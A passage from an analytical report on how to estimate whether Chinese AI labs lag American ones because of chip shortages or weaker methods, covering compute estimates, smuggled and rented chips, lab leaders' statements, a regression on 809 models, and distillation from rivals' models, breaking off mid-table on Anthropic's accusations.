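All of these figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail and engineers stop to debug, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training. The final runs' share of FLOP is therefore higher than their share of spending. The remainder includes generating synthetic training data as well as running experiments.

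If followers could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. The accounts show that copying hasn't spared either company most of the cost of research. This matters for the diagnosis because experiments also produce much of a lab's know-how.

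At $2 per GPU-hour, $141 million would rent about 8,000 H800s around the clock for a year. OpenAI spent 14 times as much on research compute in 2024 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined spent in their reporting periods.

### Compute access, lab by lab

A lab's total computing capacity is the broadest quantity and the hardest to estimate, because no lab publishes a list of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates from the power needs of Nvidia's main chips that this could run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a broadly similar number. Epoch estimates that Anthropic has the equivalent of a million or more H100s, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put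 Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

Estimates like these should count the chips a lab uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, but Google DeepMind probably had less than half of that compute, because Google rents much of it to customers and uses some for other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts chips this way, though it covers only American labs so far.

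Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress published the most detailed estimates for Chinese labs in December 2026. They count compute in B300-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia B300. They estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have about 1.8 million each. Seed, the AI lab of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 350,000, and DeepSeek has 35,000. They put the compute of the top five American labs at ten times that of the top five Chinese labs, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18 times.

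Epoch's work supports the American figures. A B300 performs roughly 2.4 times as many operations per second as an H100, so 1.8 million B300s equal about 4.3 million H100s, which is 2.5 times Epoch's figure for OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would produce 2.5-fold growth in eight months. The Chinese figures can't be checked this way because no Chinese lab has disclosed its power capacity.

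IFP has campaigned for tighter chip controls, but this doesn't bias the estimate in an obvious direction. A campaigner could want to show a large American lead, which suggests that the controls are worth keeping, or could equally want to show that many chips reach China despite them.

The 10-to-1 ratio compares two groups of labs, and the ratios between individual labs differ widely from it. OpenAI has about five times the compute of Seed and about 50 times that of DeepSeek. The table shows how long each lab would need for a training run the size of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 or Grok 4 if it devoted a fifth of its chips to the run and each B300-equivalent worked 2.4 times as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did on V3.

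| Lab | B300-equivalents | GPT-5 scale (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Grok 4 scale (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | 1,800,000 | 3 days | 20 days |
| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 13 days | 100 days |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 130 days | 1,000 days |

On these assumptions, Seed could match the training compute of either GPT-5 or Grok 4 in a few months, so its chip supply limits how many experiments it can run more than how large a model it can train. DeepSeek could match GPT-5's training compute with difficulty, but matching Grok 4's would take every chip it has for 200 days.

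Pilz and Khan's ratio falls from 10 to 6.2 when they compare memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data from memory, instead of arithmetic. When a model writes text, the chip must reread the active parameters from memory for each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth therefore matters most for serving users, generating synthetic data and the part of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts tasks. Arithmetic matters more in pretraining, where the chip processes many tokens at once.

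Nvidia's H20 probably explains part of the difference. It is slow at training, but IFP found it 20% faster than the H100 at running finished models, and China had about a million of them by early 2025. An analyst should use a ratio near 10 to compare pretraining runs and one closer to 6 to compare capacity for reinforcement learning.

Some estimates compare countries instead of labs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the United States a 9-to-1 advantage over China in AI compute to argue that the country has room to slow down. The ratio is close to Pilz and Khan's, but it measures something different, because a national total includes chips that run shopping recommendations and chips that no leading lab can use.

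### Rented and smuggled chips

China's leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI. They can use chips they bought before US export controls tightened, weaker chips that Washington allowed, chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips. Rented and smuggled chips are the hardest to count.

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only place the amount between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, or roughly 280,000 to 3.8 million in Pilz and Khan's unit. That range runs from less than Seed's estimated compute to more than OpenAI and Anthropic have together. Cloud providers don't publish the figure, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia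 chips* that in August 2026 an American agency was still working out how Chinese companies rent these chips.

Smuggling estimates are also large and hard to verify. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips deliver as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's did in 2025, they equal about 560,000 B300s, more than Seed has in total. SemiAnalysis sells its chip data, so outsiders can't easily check how it reached the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

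The individual cases reported in the press are tiny by comparison. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents, first reported by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. A B300 server usually holds eight chips, so the deal would cover 256, less than 1% of DeepSeek's estimated total. *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu) reports that an Israeli security firm found 32 B300 chips through systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. These cases show that banned chips reach China, but they are almost no help in estimating how many.

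Missing these chips makes the follower look more efficient than it is. If DeepSeek secretly rented another 35,000 B300-equivalents, OpenAI's chip advantage over it would fall from about 50-fold to about 25-fold, and DeepSeek would be getting half as much from each chip as it appears to. The 6ND estimate avoids this problem because it counts the arithmetic used to train a model, which doesn't depend on where the chips were or how the lab got them. Training compute is therefore the safest of the three quantities to use for a follower that publishes its parameter and token counts.

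A model released in October reflects the chips its lab had in the spring and summer. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, before the new American licensing rule took effect, Nvidia had already begun to limit how much its overseas cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers. Any resulting shortage would show up in models released in 2027.

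### What lab leaders say about the shortage

Chinese lab leaders have publicly complained about chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang would gain if Washington relaxed the bans, and a lab can more comfortably blame its lag on a foreign government than on its own engineers. IFP, which wants stricter controls, quoted the remark as evidence that they work. Still, Liang's claim is consistent with estimates that DeepSeek has about a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute, and with the V3 report, which describes its engineers' extensive efforts to get more out of the chips they had.

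It may not apply to other labs, because DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls and limited capital both restrict Chinese labs, especially start-ups. Even Alibaba plans to invest only a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. This is more credible than a boast would be, because Zhipu gains little from saying it to customers and investors. But the statement is about the size of the gap, and a lack of chips is only one possible cause.

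Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us" in AI computing. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and export controls are easier to oppose if they seem to have failed. Blablová and Rahman reject Huang's claim, though they agree that Chinese chips are improving.

Black-market prices are useful because they don't depend on anyone's account of the shortage. Downing reported in November 2026 that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had jumped to $2.8 million. Part of that price pays smugglers for their risk, so stricter enforcement could raise it even if demand stayed the same. But buyers would not pay it if they could easily get the same computing power elsewhere, so at least some Chinese companies are short of chips and have the money to buy more.

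## Estimating performance per unit of compute

Once an analyst has the gap in effective compute and the training compute of both labs' models, the follower's compute efficiency takes one division:

follower's relative efficiency = (leader's training compute ÷ follower's training compute) ÷ gap

A result of 1 means both labs get the same capability from each FLOP, so the follower trails only because it used less compute. A result below 1 means the follower's methods are worse than the leader's. A result above 1 means they are better, and the follower would be ahead if it had used as much compute as the leader.

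If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a seven-month lag is a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute. The table divides four possible compute ratios by that gap. The last column gives the share of the gap due to compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Follower's relative efficiency | Share of the gap due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 48% |
| 4.3 | 1 | 100% |
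| 10 | 2.3 | 160% |
| 51 | 12 | 270% |

Suppose the follower lags by seven months. If the leader's compute is twice the follower's, the follower is about half as efficient and has a lot to learn from the leader. If the leader's compute is ten times the follower's, the follower is more than twice as efficient, and the leader should be studying the follower. The diagnosis changes from a know-how shortage to a chip shortage when the ratio rises above 4.3, but outsiders usually have to guess the leader's compute.

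The ratio of 51 is the wrong input because it compares OpenAI's total compute access with DeepSeek's, while the gap is between one model from each lab, and labs use different shares of their chips for a final training run. Suppose OpenAI uses a tenth of its chips for a run and DeepSeek uses half of its chips for the same number of weeks. The compute ratio between the two runs is then about 10, and DeepSeek's apparent efficiency falls from 12 times OpenAI's to 2.4 times.

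A lab's total compute access can also include chips that arrived too late to train the model being assessed. In July 2026, Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* described minutes of an investor meeting, whose authenticity DeepSeek had not confirmed. According to the minutes, most of DeepSeek's hardware had arrived in the previous two months. Those chips probably came too late to contribute much to training V4 Pro, which CAISI was already testing in April.

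### Matching a new model with an old one

The leader's compute in the formula must be the compute behind its current model. The most common error in these comparisons is to use the compute behind an older model that the follower has just matched. This credits the follower with everything the field has learned since the older model came out.

Suppose the leader trained a model with 4.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and seven months later the follower matched it with 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4.5 times less. If shared algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, any lab that had kept up, including the leader, could by then have matched the old model with 1.9 times less compute. Dividing 4.45 by 1.9 gives the follower's efficiency relative to the leader's, about 2.3. Comparing the labs on the same date gives the same answer. If the leader's latest run used 10²⁶ FLOP, that is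 10 times the follower's compute, but only 4.3 times what the leader would now need to match the follower's model, and 10 divided by 4.3 is again about 2.3.

In general, if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls s-fold a year and the follower is L months behind:

follower's relative efficiency = (older model's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ s^(L/12)

This version is handy when nobody knows how much compute the leader's newest model took. It needs a value for s instead.

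Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied this correction to DeepSeek-V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, when many commentators were treating the model's low cost as a breakthrough. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. A new model should therefore cost three to four times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which American labs had trained roughly a year earlier. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend".

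Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was 5.4 times cheaper, somewhat less than the factor of eight the trend predicts. That factor may be slightly too high, though, because Amodei also described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, then over that interval, with the same allowance for V3's weaker performance, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, and 5.4 is in the middle of that range.

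Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, and most of his inputs are personal estimates. His fourfold rate also includes cheaper and faster hardware, so the decline in FLOP alone would be slower, and V3 would compare better on FLOP. Even if he is right that V3 was on trend, DeepSeek would have been about as efficient as the leader at the same date, and V3's remaining lag would have come from compute.

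### How fast the correction grows

Estimates of s have risen a lot. Ho and colleagues' historical estimate is about threefold a year, for pretraining only. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found higher rates that were broadly consistent with earlier work. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

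A still higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. Across levels, the median decline was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, which one commenter on the full version of the post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were raising the average, but withdrew that objection when excluding them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

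These rates change the assessment of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI estimated that R1 took a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, and the two performed about equally well. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both scores. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the presumed base of o1, in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, the base of R1, seven months later. The table adjusts the tenfold ratio for those seven months.

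| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Correction for seven months | DeepSeek's efficiency relative to OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 4× | Amodei | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 10.9 | 0.9 |

The bottom rows probably correct too much. MIRI's post distinguishes between catching up with an existing capability and making progress at the frontier, and it measures the first. Catching up can be faster because a lab can train on data from a model that already has the capability. The trend also follows the models that need the least compute, whoever developed them, so dividing by it compares DeepSeek with the most compute-efficient labs rather than with OpenAI. The correction should use the rate at which the leader's own methods improve. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b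 took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the MMLU scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Epoch AI derives a rough estimate of two- to fivefold improvement a year.

With rates of three- to tenfold, DeepSeek is an estimated 2.6 to 5.3 times as efficient as OpenAI. But if o1 took a third of the compute that Epoch AI guessed, the range drops to between 0.9 and 1.8, which changes the diagnosis from a clear DeepSeek advantage to rough parity.

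*What went into training DeepSeek-R1* compares V3 with base models from the leading American labs and estimates that DeepSeek is about six months behind them in software efficiency. If efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, DeepSeek would be 0.3 to 0.6 times as efficient as the leaders. The two essays, both from the same research group, reach opposite conclusions mainly because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows how much compute their models took to train.

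A comparison with Meta avoids that problem, since Meta published the details of its Llama models. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse. It was also released eight months earlier. At threefold a year, eight months of shared progress improves efficiency by a factor of 2.1, which accounts for the difference in compute but not for V3's higher scores. DeepSeek was therefore more efficient than Meta at the time. This is good evidence against a general American advantage in methods, although Meta was not the leading lab.

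The correction is also partly circular. To estimate s from models made by many labs, researchers have often assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, so an analyst who uses such a rate to find out whether one lab has better methods has partly assumed the answer. *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that one of its author's own papers made this assumption and calls it "clearly false". Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

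### Liang Wenfeng's estimates

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, estimated how far Chinese labs lagged in methods. He said the best of them might need twice as much compute as the best foreign labs because of weaker model structure and training dynamics, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. Together, these gaps would mean using four times the compute for the same result, a relative efficiency of 0.25.

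This is a same-date comparison, so it needs no correction for shared progress. A fourfold deficit takes 15 months to make up if progress is threefold a year, and seven months if it is tenfold. Liang said people often put China one or two years behind. If shared progress was near its historical rate, weaker methods alone could have explained a lag that long.

Liang knew DeepSeek's efficiency well but had only an outsider's view of OpenAI's, so his estimate is partly a guess. It does go against what a Chinese lab would normally want to advertise. It is also compatible with his complaint about chip bans in the same interview, since a lab that needs four times as much compute for each result suffers more from any chip shortage.

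V3 came out five months after the interview, and its efficiency was at least close to the American trend. By 2026 Liang's account had also changed, if the leaked minutes are genuine. Zhang reports that Liang attributed all the differences between Chinese and American AI, including those in talent and model capability, to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and got comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute.

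The twentieth is ambiguous. It could refer to the compute behind the older American models that DeepSeek has now matched. In that case, 12 to 18 months of shared progress reduces the factor of 20 to between 3.8 and 6.7 if progress is threefold a year, or to between 0.6 and 2 if it is tenfold. The twentieth could also refer to the compute that American labs use now. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the gap is then 12 to 42, and DeepSeek's relative efficiency is 0.5 to 1.7. All of these results are higher than the 0.25 of 2024, so the minutes are consistent with DeepSeek having closed most of its deficit in methods. Most of them are also far below the twentyfold advantage in efficiency that the twentieth seems to imply.

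The minutes are weak evidence. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round days after the comments went viral, but this doesn't establish that the wording is accurate. Liang was also speaking to investors, and a founder who blames everything on compute gives them a simple reason to invest more.

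Other remarks attributed to Liang at the same meeting contradict the claim that compute explains everything. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which rests on an unconfirmed recording, Liang says that the post-training gap comes mainly from high-quality data annotation, the work of writing and grading the examples that a model learns from. He says that American labs started earlier, that Chinese labs had been doing it seriously for only half a year, and that neither money nor chips determined the speed of progress. In another answer, however, he says that DeepSeek can't afford as much annotation as the Americans, so money apparently matters somewhat. He also says that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. A lab can't fix this problem by buying chips, and much of it counts as missing know-how under the definitions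 used here. Liang expected Chinese labs to handle it fairly well within a year.

### A regression on 809 models

A comparison of two models can go wrong because one of them is unusual. Mertens and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing 809 models at once, released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measure performance by the score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then convert each score to log-odds, Y = ln(y / (1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1 for a score of 73%. Their regression is:

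Y = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

C is training compute, and ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. The period effect represents shared algorithmic progress and is the same for all models released in the same one of three periods. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is the same for all of one company's models. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

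All the effects are in log-odds, but they convert easily into compute. A developer whose models score 0.789 higher than expected does as well as it would with ten times the compute and no such advantage. So an effect is worth a compute factor of:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The effect for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.692 relative to the first (October 2022 to September 2023). That gives M = 7.5, so a lab in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. Between the midpoints of the two periods, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the historical rate. But the figure was already 7.8 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. The result also varies with the sample, as the same conversion gives 2.2 for the ten major developers alone and 51 for the larger half of their models.

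Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor matters. They add the factors to the regression in every possible order, record how much each one improves the fit, and average the improvements. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and model effects explain 47%. Developer effects and shared progress together account for the remaining 21%. Among the major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Developer effects explain between 14% and 34% of the variation, depending on the sample.

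These developer effects come closer to measuring know-how directly than anything else in the literature. The table converts some of them into compute factors, using the coefficients and standard errors in the paper's appendix. Each factor is relative to a group of small developers, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
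| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 | 0.2 to 390 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10.5 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61 | 37 to 99 |

OpenAI seems to be 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek and 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba, but these estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence of a know-how gap. OpenAI's range runs from 0.2 to 550 times the efficiency of a typical small developer. If the errors for OpenAI and DeepSeek were independent, OpenAI could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 300 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

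These ranges assume the slope is exactly 0.789, although its standard error is 0.192. Uncertainty about the slope is probably also the main reason OpenAI's standard error is so large. OpenAI's models are far bigger than those of the small developers, so the regression has to extrapolate how well a small developer would have done with vastly more compute. For a company whose models take 1,000 times the compute of the comparison group, an error of 0.192 in the slope shifts the developer effect by 0.58, a factor of more than five in efficiency. A slightly steeper slope would attribute more of OpenAI's high scores to compute and less to its methods. The data contain too few small OpenAI models to settle how much each contributes, so the regression can't reliably separate OpenAI's chips from its know-how.

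DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is probably too low, because Mertens and colleagues overstate V3's compute, which makes DeepSeek look less efficient. They list it as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 18 times too high because it counts all of the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. If they overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model by as much, the corrected factor would be about 41. Some of DeepSeek's older models use all their parameters for every token and would need no correction, so the true factor is likely between 2.3 and 41. Because that range includes OpenAI's 10.5, the ranking of the two labs is unreliable.

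Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, at about 61 times the efficiency of the small developers, though neither led the field with its own models. Mertens and colleagues find weak evidence that developers of smaller models are more efficient, and they count the use of a stronger teacher model toward a company's efficiency. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, are known for their heavy use of synthetic training data. A factor of 61 at that scale doesn't mean Microsoft could have built a better GPT-4.5 than OpenAI with the same compute.

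Within companies, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, a spread nearly as wide as the one between companies. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the factor is 186. If efficiency within companies roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 41 implies that a typical model is about four times more or less efficient than its developer's average. That difference is as large as the 4.3-fold gap for a seven-month lag. A single pair of models, such as R1 and o1, is therefore weak evidence about the two labs that made them, even when both compute figures are right.

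### Compute's share at the frontier

The paper's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure does not measure how much of China's lag is caused by a lack of chips.

Mertens and colleagues divided the predicted scores of two models among the four factors: Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's predicted score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These shares describe what it took to reach a given score, whereas the US–China gap is a difference between two models at the same date. The compute ratio between those two models is also much smaller than the ratio between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2, which is about 5,000 to 1 by the paper's figures.

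The share of a performance gap attributed to compute depends largely on how much the models differ in training compute. Suppose one model's developer is 4.6 times as efficient as the other's, which is the paper's estimate for OpenAI and DeepSeek. If the first model also took 5,000 times the compute, compute accounts for 85% of the difference in effective compute, measured on a log scale. With the same advantage in know-how, the share falls to 60% if the model took ten times the compute, and to 31% if it took twice the compute.

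The figure of 5,000 is doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That estimate works out to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which came out more than four months later. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Epoch estimates for Grok 4, compute's contribution to the improvement since Llama 2 would fall from 2.9 to 2.2 in log-odds. The scores rose by 2.5 in total, so compute would still be the largest factor.

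Because these estimates are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without the 16 models that rely on them. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributes 1.5 to the improvement since Llama 2, more than any other factor. But this result uses 10^25.8 FLOP for V3. If V3's compute is calculated from active parameters only, with the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5 and shared progress 0.7. (The published column has another error, since its four components add up to 1.2 but the printed total is 2.5.) The repeated analysis therefore doesn't confirm the importance of compute once V3's compute is corrected.

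Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they put the ten back, compute's role at the frontier shrank, though it remained the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* helps explain this, since it found that o1 did far better than GPT-4o in mathematics and science without much more training compute. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o1 scores 2.28 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, even though o1 came out first and, by rough estimates for both models, took about a hundredth of the compute. GPT-4.5 is the frontier model in the regression only because o1 was excluded.

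In March 2025, Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, stopped updating the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. The sample therefore contains none of the models used for the 2026 lag estimates. Each company also has a single estimated effect for the whole period, which hides any change in its methods. DeepSeek's estimate would average Liang's fourfold deficit of July 2024 with V3's near-parity that December.

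## Allowing for capability copied from rivals' models

The efficiency calculation attributes any capability that a follower's own training compute can't explain to the follower's methods. If the follower trained partly on answers from the leader's model, some of that capability came from the leader. The leader used a lot of compute to train that model, and the follower's total includes none of it. The follower then looks efficient even though it has neither more chips nor better methods.

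In the strict sense, distillation means training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the open model Olmo 3, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that companies selling access to their models don't reveal these probabilities. A rival instead collects the model's written answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to predict that text.

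An analyst can't easily correct for distillation by adding the missing compute to the follower's total. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides the compute for distillation into two parts, running the teacher to produce the text and training the student on it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generated 100 billion tokens, that would take 4 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which is too little to affect the comparison. The compute that matters went into training the teacher, and there is no obvious way to assign a share of it to each customer who copies the answers.

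Distillation can require a significant amount of compute. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small language models with and without a teacher model, and included the compute the teacher used to process the training text. In two of three set-ups, distillation was less compute-efficient than ordinary training, even though the student needed less data. Lambert says the Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours to produce synthetic data.

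Distillation also makes it harder to predict what a follower would achieve with more chips. A follower that measures as twice as efficient as the leader should pull ahead if given the leader's chips, but it may not if the extra efficiency comes from copying. Copying requires a stronger model to copy, and its benefit shrinks as the follower approaches the frontier. A distilled model can still sometimes surpass a stronger model. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

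### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest data come from DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares them on three tests: AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (an easier set of competition problems), and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
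| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or some four billion tokens, for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

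A difference that large suggests that the choice of test matters as much as the method. Between the largest and smallest Qwen models, scores fall by 10 points on MATH, 28 on GPQA and 44 on AIME. AIME is also a mathematics test, so mathematics doesn't always distil better than science. Small models do well on MATH because it is now easy. On GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25%, the smallest model barely beats chance. The comparison also overstates the benefit of distillation, because the original Qwen2.5 models didn't reason at length before answering. Part of the gain came from adopting reasoning, which Alibaba could have learned to do without a teacher.

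Olmo 3 gives a broader estimate. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means a sixth of the training compute. The team improved other things besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation saved in that project. Another lab with a better teacher could conceivably save more.

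OpenAI's "mini" models offer a third, rougher comparison. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The three comparisons measure different things (tokens, parameters, and scores at a given amount of compute), so the estimate can't be much more precise than "several-fold". A lab that wants only a narrow skill can save far more compute.

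### What the follower still has to do itself

Labs use distilled text mostly at the start of post-training, to show a model what good reasoning looks like. Copying helps much less in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which works well only on the model's own attempts because it adjusts what that model tends to do. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and that another model's output can't replace them. The follower therefore needs its own chips, its own collection of tasks and the engineering to run them at scale.

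Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important as labs do more reinforcement learning. It supplied most of the improvement over the base model when labs did little reinforcement learning, but now supplies a smaller part. He thinks it still helps a lot when a lab enters a new field, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, where American labs are far ahead.

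Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese labs much. His best evidence is R1-Zero, the preliminary version of R1, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without worked examples of reasoning. This worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. A lab with no rival model to copy can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train on the correct solutions, though this takes extra compute. Beren works at Zyphra, which itself distils from other models, so he has a reason to play down the practice, but the R1-Zero result doesn't depend on his opinion.

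Distillation can make up for a shortage of either chips or know-how. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute, since a lab that has money but can't buy chips can still pay for a rival model's answers. Beren thinks it mainly replaces the human experts whom American labs pay to solve problems and write down their reasoning. This fits remarks attributed to DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng that the company couldn't afford as much annotation as the Americans. Heavy copying is therefore weak evidence about which shortage a lab has.

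A follower that distils well has a real skill, though one that is less useful at the frontier. Text from a strong teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse, and Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

### The accusations and the replies

In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models, according to Mahmood, who testified to the same committee. That month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude to train their own models. Freifeld reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic added Alibaba to its accusations in a June letter to two senators. Alibaba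 didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that range to Anthropic's counts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Implied tokens |
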